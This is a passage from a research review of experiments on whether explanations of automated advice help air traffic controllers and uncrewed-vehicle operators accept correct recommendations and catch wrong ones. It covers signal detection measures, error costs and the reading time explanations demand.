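| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised, over group | 0.53 | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
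| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group, over optimised | 0.61 | Larger for optimised than for the other two |

The effects are large but do not all favour personal advice. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice modelled on their own solutions. They usually accepted the optimised advice unchanged but tended to adjust the other two types slightly.

Part of the reason is that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. Each controller had solved a given situation only six times, which was too little data to train a reliable individual model, so the researchers built the personal models from patterns they found in the solutions. A few controllers did much the same thing every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how far apart the two aircraft passed.

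The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and used small turns, with a target gap of about 7 miles. In Sweden it came later, with a target gap of about 10.5 miles, more than twice the required minimum. A controller who normally leaves 7 miles would probably see the Swedish advice as a needless detour.

The results are more consistent when compared with the controllers' own ratings of similarity. In the first Italian conflict, they rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the "personal" advice. In all three tests where the type of advice affected agreement, controllers agreed more with the types they rated as more like their own. This supports the idea that matching matters, but less strongly than it seems, because the controllers gave both ratings during the same pause and someone who liked the advice may simply have marked it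 up on both scales.

An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided the problem of imperfect models by showing 16 controllers replays of their own past solutions disguised as a machine's advice. According to Westin and colleagues, the controllers accepted this advice more often, agreed with it more and responded faster than when the advice did not match their own solutions.

Advice in a controller's own style is easier to accept but not necessarily better. If a controller tends to overlook aircraft already at the level she is about to use, a perfect imitation of her would overlook them too, and she would take the matching advice as confirmation. Cocchioni and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that imitating individuals could make the system less efficient, and recommend that it look for the best solution and adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible and appropriate.

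### Why the fuller displays made no overall difference

Westin and colleagues expected controllers to respond more favourably when the display showed more. They found no main effect of the display, and the slight differences they did see were in the opposite direction.

Their explanation is that the fuller displays made the intended gap easier to see. Suppose a controller likes to leave 7 miles and the advice would leave 10.5. With only a line on the screen, she may accept the advice because it looks about right. When the display also shows "10.5 miles" in text, she sees the difference and adjusts the heading. Another controller, who likes to leave 10 miles, sees the same text and is reassured. If the display lowers agreement for one controller and raises it for the other, the average may not change.

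Some of the results fit this account. In the second Italian conflict, fuller displays raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it with the personal and optimised advice. The researchers also split the controllers into two halves by how close their usual gap was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. With the fullest display in the same conflict, the typical controller in the closer half left the optimised advice alone, while the typical controller in the other half changed the gap by 2.57 miles.

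These comparisons are not very reliable, however. If the researchers compared the two halves on all seven measures for each of the three displays and four conflicts, they ran 84 tests, and about four would be significant by chance alone. They report 11, so some of the differences are probably real, but any single one could be due to chance. In one of the 11, the controllers whose preferences were further from the advice agreed with it more.

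The finding of no overall effect is also limited because, for acceptance and understanding, the researchers compared all nine combinations of advice and display at once, which does not isolate the effect of the display. Ratings of understanding also had little room to rise. In both Swedish conflicts, when the display showed only a line, the middle half of these ratings for personal advice were already between 5 and 6 out of 6.

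Agreement, like the share of recommendations that controllers accept, is a poor measure of an explanation's value. Westin and colleagues themselves note that a controller who understands the advice better may agree with it less. A display was useful if it prompted her to correct a 10.5-mile gap.

### ARTIMATION: a bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

In ARTIMATION, researchers explained a genetic algorithm, which, like Falcon's optimiser, improves a batch of candidate solutions over many rounds. It scores each set of routes on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are, and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It ends with a proposed solution and many discarded ones, which can be used to explain the proposal.

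Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, compared three displays:

- The "black box" showed only the proposed solution: each aircraft's route, the instructions in order along it, and the smallest distance between aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the routes the algorithm had explored were safe, and red areas where they led to conflict.
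- The storyboard showed the solution step by step in a series of pictures. It could also include a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if she delayed.

Later summaries often report that controllers preferred the bare solution, and the original paper confirms this. Eight of the nine experts in its preliminary results said so when interviewed, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. (The paper's method section describes 16 participants aged 21 to 29, who cannot be the same people as these nine, all with more than ten years' experience.)

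The experts' questionnaire answers were less one-sided. These are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
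| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The two explanations made the solution harder to take in and did not give the experts a better sense of why the system had proposed it. In hard conflicts, where one would expect an explanation to help most, all three displays got the same average score.

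Hurter and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more explanation increases trust and awareness. The scores fit this conclusion, but with only nine people the differences are tiny. Average confidence was 3.22 for the heat map, which is 29 points in total against 26 for the bare solution, a gap that three people could create by each giving one more point.

The full study, reported by Hurter, Degas and colleagues in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, did not confirm the gain in trust, finding no significant difference between the displays. The 21 participants were 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students about to leave the training college. (The abstract swaps the two numbers.) Across both groups, participants rated the bare solution more acceptable than the heat map or the storyboard, and understood it better than the storyboard.

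In the later results, all 11 experts preferred the bare solution, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Some of them were probably among the nine in the preliminary results, so the two counts should not be added. The students were more divided, with six choosing the bare solution, three the heat map and one the storyboard. Those who liked the heat map thought it left them free to find their own solution and to allow for factors the algorithm left out, such as turbulence.

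The displays ranked differently on recordings of brain activity, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers used an index based on the difference in one type of electrical activity between the right and left front of the brain, which they treat as a sign of how attracted a person is to something. Experts scored highest on it with the storyboard and students with the heat map. The researchers suggest that experts may like the explanations instinctively and reject them after thinking about their work. However, attraction to a display doesn't show that a controller would find it useful in an operations room.

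The setting limits what the preference can show. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would choose. They had no other traffic to control. The experts said, based on their experience of real work, that the bare solution would save time. They may well be right, but the experiment could not measure the saving because everyone had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds. The published results also cover how participants rated their own performance, but not how good their solutions were.

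### Irrelevant, cluttered or unnecessary?

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that the explanations didn't cover what the controllers wanted to know. The heat map showed where the algorithm had found safe routes. But experts told Hurter and colleagues that they would often make small changes to several aircraft to avoid penalising one flight too much, whereas the algorithm tended to move fewer aircraft. They were also unsure what the algorithm took into account. Neither the heat map nor the storyboard would show them why it had put the whole burden on one flight, because that depends on how the designers chose to score the solutions.

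MAHALO's text was relevant to the question of how far apart the aircraft would pass, but less useful to a controller who wondered why the agent had picked one aircraft and not the other. The Bluebird researchers chose what to display after talking to controllers, who then found it helpful "to some extent". Controllers may have responded more warmly to Bluebird's display because its content was different, or because they had no plainer display to compare it with.

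In ARTIMATION, experts complained that the coloured areas cluttered the display and made it hard to pick out the routes and the conflicting pairs. Red was also a bad choice, because on a controller's screen it signals something that needs immediate action. The storyboard took so long to read that some thought it would need a second screen. A better design could fix some of these problems, but Falcon's display suggests it wouldn't fix them all, since a fuller plan means more to check even when the drawing is clear.

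Clutter explains MAHALO's results less well. Its solution-space diagram also adds shapes to the radar picture, but according to Cocchioni and colleagues, controllers appreciated it because it related the advice to the traffic problem and helped them form solutions of their own. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) report in *Solution Space Path Planning* that the Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, put a display based on the same idea into service in 2024. That display shows controllers which headings and speeds are safe and leaves the choice to them. Controllers seem willing to accept a complicated picture if they can use it to decide, and the students who liked ARTIMATION's heat map also described it as something they could use in this way.

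Much of the advice probably also needed no explaining. In MAHALO, each conflict involved two aircraft at the same level, and by the end the controllers had seen versions of it many times. Four of ARTIMATION's first nine experts thought that AI solutions were not useful at all with only two aircraft. In the example with S, A and B, the hard part is seeing that B prevents A from descending. Without B, few controllers would need to be told why one of the two remaining aircraft has to move.

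ARTIMATION's "black box" display also included more explanation than its name suggests. It showed every instruction in order, where each aircraft would turn, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. Procter and colleagues treat this kind of information as an explanation when they display Falcon's plans. The experts therefore preferred a plan on its own to a plan with added material about how the algorithm had searched, which is different from preferring unexplained advice to explained advice. A heading with no plan or distance, like MAHALO's plainest display, would have been a fairer test of whether controllers can do without explanation.

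Probably no single reason covers both projects. Clutter and an already informative plan explain most of what the experts said in ARTIMATION, while the easy conflicts and the use of agreement as a measure seem more important in MAHALO. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency is not required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". That is of little use as a design rule, though it may describe how controllers behaved in the experiment. Controllers don't know beforehand whether the system is right, and they need information about the advice to find out. MAHALO's experiment wasn't built around wrong advice, so it can't show what they would lose without that information.

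### Newer work

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated these comparisons with controllers. In 2025, Fennedy and colleagues interviewed controllers about explanations. Hamm's participants in 2026 came from industry and science. Mallard's displays had not reached controllers when its developers described them in January 2026.

Other recent projects are still at the design stage. Zou and colleagues have built a route planner around the solution-space idea, so that it searches in terms a controller can picture. It finds a route in under 4 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, fast enough to answer "what if" questions as the controller asks them. They designed it to be interpretable but did not test that with users. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) examines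 what controllers would require of automation that adapts to changes in demand.

The closest recent evidence comes from drone traffic. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou concludes that showing people how a planning algorithm works can improve their understanding, but that time pressure and workload may limit its use in operations. Operators may also need it less as they gain expertise or come to trust the system. ARTIMATION's results are consistent with the effect of expertise, since all the experts but only six of the ten students chose the bare solution. But the experts also trusted the system less than the students did, so greater trust cannot be why they wanted less explanation.

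## Do explanations help operators decline wrong advice?

Unlike MAHALO's researchers, psychologists who study the control of uncrewed vehicles have designed experiments around wrong advice. They make the advice wrong in a known share of cases, vary how much the display shows, and count participants' mistakes. In most of these experiments, people with a fuller display accepted more of the right advice but were no better at declining the wrong advice.

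### Agreement, trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

The share of advice that people accept doesn't measure whether they accept right advice or decline wrong advice, and trust ratings are an even less direct measure. A display that reveals an agent to be unreliable should lower trust, so a rise in trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

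Counting the cases in which a person and the system are both wrong can also be misleading, because the person might have made the same mistake without the system. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, measured over-reliance this way, so it needed a control group that saw no AI suggestions. On the questions the AI got wrong, the control group made significantly fewer errors than the people who had seen its suggestions, so the suggestions misled some of them.

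Researchers can also ask people for an answer before revealing the advice. This shows who changed their mind, but it makes everyone solve the problem first, which an operator with advice already on screen might not do.

### Two rates and two costs

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of right advice that the operator accepts and the share of wrong advice that she declines. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. One controller accepts all 100. Another uses a display that helps her catch three of the five errors but also leads her to decline four right recommendations.

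| | Accepts everything | Uses the display |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice accepted** | 95 of 95 (100%) | 91 of 95 (96%) |
| **Wrong advice declined** | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| **Total mistakes** | 5 | 6 |

By the total, the display does harm. But accepting wrong advice is usually the more serious mistake. Let w be the cost of accepting wrong advice and r the cost of declining right advice. Then

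> accepting everything: 5w
>
> using the display: 2w + 4r

The display is worth having if accepting wrong advice does more than 1⅓ times as much harm as declining right advice. If it does ten times as much, accepting everything does as much harm as declining right advice 50 times, and using the display does as much harm as declining it 24 times.

Whether the display is worthwhile also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and both rates stay the same, the display prevents 0.6 errors on average per 1,000 recommendations and leads the controller to decline about 42 good ones. Accepting wrong advice would then have to be about 70 times as harmful as declining good advice to justify the display. That may well be true if the comparison is between a loss of separation and a needless turn. Still, as an agent improves, false suspicions and the time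 spent reading the display make up a larger share of its drawbacks.

Rare errors are also hard to study. If a controller catches three errors out of five, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Researchers would need about 2,000 recommendations to observe 100 errors from an agent that is right 95% of the time. This is a good reason for them to make the advice wrong much more often in experiments than would be acceptable in an operations room.

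### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

Early experiments were encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants command a team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent proposed two plans and recommended one. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. As the display showed more about the agent, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase.

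Stowers and colleagues, in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), compared a map of proposed routes, the same map with the agent's reasoning, and the same map with both the reasoning and the uncertainties in the agent's plans. They too reported better performance.

Overall performance combines how often operators accept correct advice with how often they decline wrong advice, so it can improve even if they catch no more errors. Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments and reported the two rates separately.

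In the group's task, a participant chooses which of two vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the screen shows how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its route. A program called the Recommender suggests which vehicle to send, but sometimes suggests the wrong one because it misses a symbol or miscalculates its effect.

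The simplest display shows how the Recommender weighs the three scores. The most detailed one also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each score, and a bar graph of the conditions it counted and how much it added or subtracted for each. In NIST's terms, these additions mainly give more of the "how". They also give some of the "why", because the graph shows what the Recommender predicts will happen if the participant sends either vehicle.

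Operators can see the errors on the fuller display. If the Recommender has missed some rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not above the vehicle's bar. Similarly, if a controller sees aircraft E on her radar but not on the agent's list of relevant aircraft, she has a clue that the agent may have missed it.

The table covers four experiments from three papers: *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff and colleagues, 2024) and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025). Arrows run from the plainer display to the fuller one.

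| Experiment | Advice that was right | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice declined | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2024, 131 students** | 75% | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.9 → 10.7 s | 4.6 → 4.3 out of 10 |
| **2024, 193 people** | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | No significant difference | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 58 → 53 out of 100 |
| **2025, 73 students** | 80% | 88% → 92% | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not compared |
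| **2025, 88 students** | 80% | Rose | No significant difference | Fell | No significant difference |

The first row covers the 64 students who had no information about the Recommender's confidence. In the experiment with 193 people, the plainer display already included the Recommender's final scores. Participants in that experiment also had to say whether the information on the screen was accurate, and an acceptance counted only if they answered this correctly too.

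With the fuller displays, people accepted more right advice in all four experiments, often decided faster, and sometimes found the work easier. But they did not decline significantly more of the wrong advice in any of the experiments. In the experiment with 131 students, average trust rose from 2.41 to 2.60 on a five-point scale, but the students caught errors at almost exactly the same rate, so trust alone would have been a misleading measure of safety.

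The size of the benefit depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For every 100 missions in that experiment, 75 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong. Students with the plainer display declined about 11 right ones and accepted 7 wrong ones. With the fuller display, they declined about 7 right ones and accepted about 7 wrong ones. The number of mistakes fell by about a quarter. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as harmful as declining right advice, the total harm fell by only 9%.

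In practice missions without advice, the students picked the right vehicle 84% of the time. With advice, they picked it in about 82% of missions with the plainer display and 86% with the fuller one. This comparison is rough, because the practice missions came first and were different from the later ones, but it suggests that the advice added little until the students could see more of the calculation.

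### Better at telling right from wrong, but more inclined to agree

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's title says that transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, which seems to conflict with the unchanged rate for wrong advice. The explanation lies in signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. It uses two measures:

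> d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)
>
> c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means a person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means they are more inclined to agree with advice of either kind.

With the plainer display, the students accepted 85% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.62 and a c of −0.23. With the fuller display, they accepted 91% and 27%, for a d′ of 1.95 and a c of −0.36. (The published averages differ a little because the researchers calculated the measures for each student first.)

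The students therefore became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree. The two changes almost cancelled out for wrong advice. If their inclination to agree had stayed the same, they would have declined about 77% of the wrong advice instead of 73%, and accepted about 89% of the right advice instead of 91%.

The students' greater readiness to agree may have been reasonable. When three-quarters of the advice is right and all mistakes are equally bad, a person with a d′ of 1.95 makes the fewest mistakes with a c of about −0.56, so the students could have made fewer mistakes by agreeing somewhat more often. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as declining right advice, the best c is about +0.62, which means leaning towards declining. The same display could therefore suit a game that pays a small bonus for each correct choice, but leave an operator too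 ready to agree when an error could cause an accident.

Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled the difference between fuller and plainer displays across six of the group's experiments. With fuller displays, people were better at telling right advice from wrong and accepted right advice more often, but how often they declined wrong advice did not change significantly. They also decided faster, reported a lower workload, gave higher trust ratings and were more inclined to agree with the advice. Pooling makes the result less likely to be a fluke of one experiment, but all six used much the same task.

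At least one experiment found that people whose display gave more information about the system declined wrong advice less often and were worse at telling it from right advice. Bhaskara and colleagues ran the experiment, and this account of it comes from Tatasciore and colleagues (2024).

Explanations in words can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper still reports improved appropriate reliance, because its overall score combines responses to right and wrong advice, but it cautions that the improvement does not mean people could tell the two apart.

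### Do people check what they can see?

A display can help operators catch an error only if they look for one. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft and colleagues, 2023), participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Those with a fuller display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The display seems to have reassured them. Fewer checks saved time and money when the advice was right, but removed a chance to discover that it was wrong.

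When the researchers raised the stakes of a decision, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice. This suggests that people can be more careful when they have a reason. But there was no such effect in the first of the two 2025 experiments, which used similar high-risk missions where a mistake cost participants more of their bonus.

The 2025 experiments also tested whether people would make better use of the fuller display if they had to ask for it. Students asked for it in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although doing so carried no penalty and did not clutter the screen. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never asked for it. Those who asked only some of the time did so mostly for missions they considered difficult. Decisions were no more accurate when students had the choice than when either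 display was shown all the time.

Part of the problem is that students asked for help when the mission looked hard to them. The Recommender could also be wrong when the mission looked easy, and students who felt sure of the answer had little reason to ask.

One possible remedy is to withhold the recommendation and show only the information behind it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. Depending on their group, students saw the system's final scores, its full calculation, or neither. The system's recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

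Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at judging whether the displayed information was accurate (correct in 94% of missions, against 93% with one), so they probably examined it a little more closely. But they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%) and took about a second longer, so any gain in scrutiny did not make up for losing advice that was usually right. The extra information improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

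*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds. The first kind pushes people to consider the evidence themselves, for example by making them commit to an answer before seeing the advice. The second helps them understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or a statement of how certain the system is. The continuous hints that Zhang and colleagues gave to pilots belong to the first kind, and the displays in the vehicle experiments mostly belong to the second.

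Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also showed 67 of their 131 students whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, which the students knew meant 90% and 60%. These confidence levels were accurate, but showing them improved none of the overall results. Students declined 74% of the wrong advice when the Recommender was less confident, and only 64% when it was more confident.

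That is a reasonable way to use the information, but it means the errors made with high confidence got through most easily. The researchers also cite an older study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice forming in flight. Information about the system's confidence made the pilots less likely to over-rely on its advice, but many rejected any advice given with low confidence, even when it was right.

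### Ships and the vessels a system considered

Research on ship collision avoidance is closer to air traffic control, because the display shows moving traffic and the system recommends a manoeuvre. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) propose layers that show what the system has perceived, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans to do. The first two layers correspond roughly to "how", and the planned actions help explain "why".

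In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also tested such displays with 34 navigators. Each navigator interpreted the displays in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of detail. The researchers measured situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), workload and performance. The study is a valuable test of whether professionals understand a display, but an operator can understand a system's planned action without noticing that it is wrong.

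In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), participants preferred the transparency layers that helped them anticipate what would happen. However, the layers did not improve every aspect of situation awareness, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. A navigator who can easily follow the system's plan may stop making her own, and then have nothing to compare the system's plan with.

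Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified collision avoidance task with an imperfect aid. In their first experiment, people who were told beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed it more often and performed better. This "how" explanation was given in training instead of on the screen. Following an aid that is usually right will generally improve performance, so the result does not show that people became better at spotting its mistakes.

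### When can an explanation expose an error?

An explanation can help an operator decline wrong advice only under certain conditions. Three plausible ones are that checking the advice is easier than solving the problem from scratch, that the operator has information from outside the system, and that the error shows in the explanation. In the earlier case, the agent recommends the climb for S but has overlooked aircraft E at flight level 360.

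The controller needs less effort to compare a short list of relevant aircraft with the radar than to work out every option for S and A. If she had to work through Falcon's plans for a dozen flights, she might as well find her own solution.

**Independent information**

E is on her radar, so she can notice that it is missing from the list. If a fault has removed E from the data that both she and the agent receive, an explanation of the agent's reasoning won't show her that it is missing. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent's errors came from outside information, such as the commander's intent, which an operator may have and a system may lack.

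A list of the aircraft the agent took into account lets the controller see that one is missing, but it would not show other kinds of error. Suppose the agent expects S to reach level 360 in two minutes, but S is heavy and needs six, so it will come too close to A before it gets there. The list would be correct and the plan would look sensible. The controller could see the error only if the display also gave the agent's expected time of arrival at 360.

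The vehicle experiments met the last two conditions by design. The students could read every relevant condition on the map, and the full display showed which ones the Recommender had missed or miscalculated. It is less certain that checking was quick. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average without extra information, 19.9 seconds with the final scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with the full calculation. Students have to redo the sum to check a final score. With the full calculation on the screen, they can compare each step with the map, which is quicker but still takes time.

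After each mission, those students had to say whether the information had been accurate, and they were right about 93% of the time. Even if every wrong answer was a missed error, they must have noticed at least three-quarters of the inaccurate displays, so the errors were visible enough to catch.

The three conditions make it possible for an operator to catch an error but do not ensure it. Theories of attention suggest that people examine information when they expect it to be worth the effort, so they have little reason to do so when a system is nearly always right. In the experiment with 193 people, those using the fuller display declined wrong advice less often when the system was 90% reliable than when it was 65% reliable. This is weak support for the theories, because there was no such difference with the plainer display and the contrast between the two displays was not statistically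 significant.

A better agent makes fewer errors, but its operators learn that checking rarely finds one. A display tested with an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time may therefore work less well with one that is wrong once in a thousand times.

### What carries over to controllers

Expertise probably helps operators decline wrong advice, and controllers know far more about traffic than students know about sending vehicles to a search area. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI gave only its answer, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is a reason not to assume that experts will recognize a bad explanation, though it does not prove that the reasoning removed the tutors' advantage.

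Controllers may also be harder to persuade than students. Fuller displays made the students more inclined to agree with the advice, but had no such overall effect on MAHALO's controllers, who could compare the advice with their own solutions.

Other differences put controllers at a disadvantage. The students dealt with one mission at a time, while a controller must watch other aircraft while reading a recommendation. The errors in the experiments were also unusually easy to display, because the Recommender either left out a symbol or got a number wrong. A failure to ensure separation, like Hawk's, would be harder to show.

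Declining was easier for the students as well. They had only two vehicles to choose from, so a student who suspected the recommended one was wrong could correct the mistake by picking the other. A controller who declines the climb still has to find another remedy and check it. Catching an error early therefore helps her much more than catching it late, but the share of wrong advice declined does not reflect this difference.

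Finally, the students learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right. A controller rarely gets such clear feedback. If she declines a good climb and turns S behind A, both aircraft pass safely and she never finds out that the climb would have worked. If she accepts a climb that was safe only because S happened to climb quickly, the advice still looks right. After months with an agent, she may have a firm opinion of how often it is wrong without having seen most of its errors.

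## What time, skill and training do explanations demand?

The controller has to read an explanation, compare it with the radar and decide whether it changes her mind, while her other aircraft keep moving. In the earlier example, S has about 4.8 minutes to reach flight level 360. If the climb takes two minutes, and the radio call, readback and crew's response take another half minute, she must decide within 2.3 minutes. If she uses all of that time and then declines the recommendation, she has 2.5 minutes left to find another remedy and carry it out.

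The time spent reading explanations also adds up. If an agent makes 40 recommendations in a busy hour, reading them takes nearly seven minutes at ten seconds per explanation, or 40 minutes at a minute per explanation.

Air traffic controllers' associations would accept extra work from a new tool only if it brought tangible improvements in safety and resilience, according to the *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) from IFATCA, their international federation.

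### When controllers want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers by video for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined running a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. The researchers then described 11 aims a controller might have and asked, for each one, whether the interviewee would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

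| The controller's aim | Who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report afterwards | All eight |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | Seven |
| Find out why the AI treated two similar conflicts differently | Six |
| Learn from the AI's solution | Six |
| Settle a disagreement with the AI | Four |
| Improve the advice slightly | Four |
| Balance several objectives | Four |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | One, and two more on request |
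| Act on advice that matches her own view | One, on request |

The other two aims were checking that the advice was safe and detecting bias, such as a tendency to deal with the higher aircraft first. Controllers expressed a strong need for explanations in both cases.

Controllers ranked ensuring safety first among the 11 aims, with a median rank of 1.5, ahead of the aims that had attracted the most requests. Reports and supervisors came last, with median ranks of 9.25 and 9.5. The differences across the whole ranking were not statistically significant, but a study of eight people could easily miss real ones. For reports, controllers wanted a different kind of help, with setting out and defending their own decisions, and two remarked that the AI could write a report "in a way that protects me".

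All eight would accept advice that matched their own view, and hardly any wanted reasons for it. This saves time, but errors that the controller and the agent share can go unnoticed. If both overlook aircraft E at level 360, they will agree on the climb, and the controller won't open the explanation that would have shown E was missing.

Five of the eight controllers thought explanations were unnecessary when they doubted an unfamiliar system. One said that someone who distrusts the system will be sceptical of its explanations too. This is hard to reconcile with Fennedy and colleagues' own view that explanations help to build trust.

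The study is a guide to what controllers expect to want. None of them saw an explanation or handled traffic during it, and the researchers took no objective measurements. Only three of the eight were qualified for area control, the kind of work in the example with S. The other five worked on approaches to airports, and some also worked in control towers.

### Self-explanatory or too complex?

In the TAPAS project, staff of the Spanish air traffic control provider tried working prototypes. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes two three-day exercises, both real-time simulations with recorded traffic from 2019. In one, planners dealt with overloaded sectors the day before the flights. In the other, controllers resolved conflicts in two upper sectors of the Madrid centre.

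The planners' tool relieved overloaded airspace sectors with measures such as holding flights on the ground. A neural network chose the delays and a decision tree trained to imitate it explained them, so the explanations did not necessarily reflect how the network made its choices. Planners could also follow every step of the calculation, which they found more than they needed for daily work but probably useful in training and certification. They already use a Eurocontrol algorithm that allocates delays without explaining them, and they trust it because it solves the problem.

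The conflict tool's designers left out a separate explanation because they thought the solutions were self-explanatory and there was too little time for one. The display listed the aircraft in each conflict, when and how close they would pass, and a ranking of possible clearances. Controllers understood it quickly and asked for it to show less, with one solution by default and others available if they looked for them. The researchers also moved the display from a second screen onto the radar screen so controllers did not have to look away from their traffic.

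In *Explainability and Trust*, Cordero states the project's conclusion: "often decisions are self-explanatory or too complex for real time". Explanation therefore belongs mainly in certification and training, where it helps people build trust in the system before they use it.

The evidence for this is limited. Most controllers said more information would not have improved their understanding, but they had not tried a version that provided more. The conflict details they found so useful are already part of the answer to the "why" question. Valle and colleagues relied on questionnaires, observation and debriefings, and recommend further research with more extensive measures of human performance.

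Whether a decision is self-explanatory also depends on the traffic. The climb for S needs a reason only because of B.

Some decisions are too complex to explain in time, but the controller still has to accept or decline them. Training may give her good grounds to believe that an agent is right 95 times out of 100, but she still won't know whether the recommendation on her screen is one of the five it gets wrong. If she can't check it, she must either accept it on the agent's record or decline it. It would often be better for the agent to recommend a simpler clearance that she can check, even if the aircraft burns more fuel.

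A controller can therefore learn in training how the agent generally chooses between a climb and a turn. During the shift, she needs the live display to show the facts that would help her judge whether a particular climb is a good one, such as which aircraft the agent considered and when S has to reach 360.

### Layers and quiet periods

Designers can divide an explanation into layers, so that an air traffic controller reads only as much as she has time for. In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) did this for an assistant that proposes the order in which arriving and departing aircraft use the single runway at Alicante airport in Spain. They started from a six-layer model for military information systems, with reading times from about ten seconds to more than an hour, and settled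 on four layers after consulting controllers.

| Layer | Content | When | Target reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Overview of expected traffic | Before or during the shift | Under 5 seconds |
| **2** | Each aircraft's place in the order, and a brief explanation of any change | During the shift | Under 10 seconds |
| **3** | The data and steps that led to the change | During the shift, on request | Under 1 minute |
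| **4** | A log of every change | After the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The times are design targets. When Venditti and colleagues wrote, they had tried the layers only in early sessions with simple prototypes.

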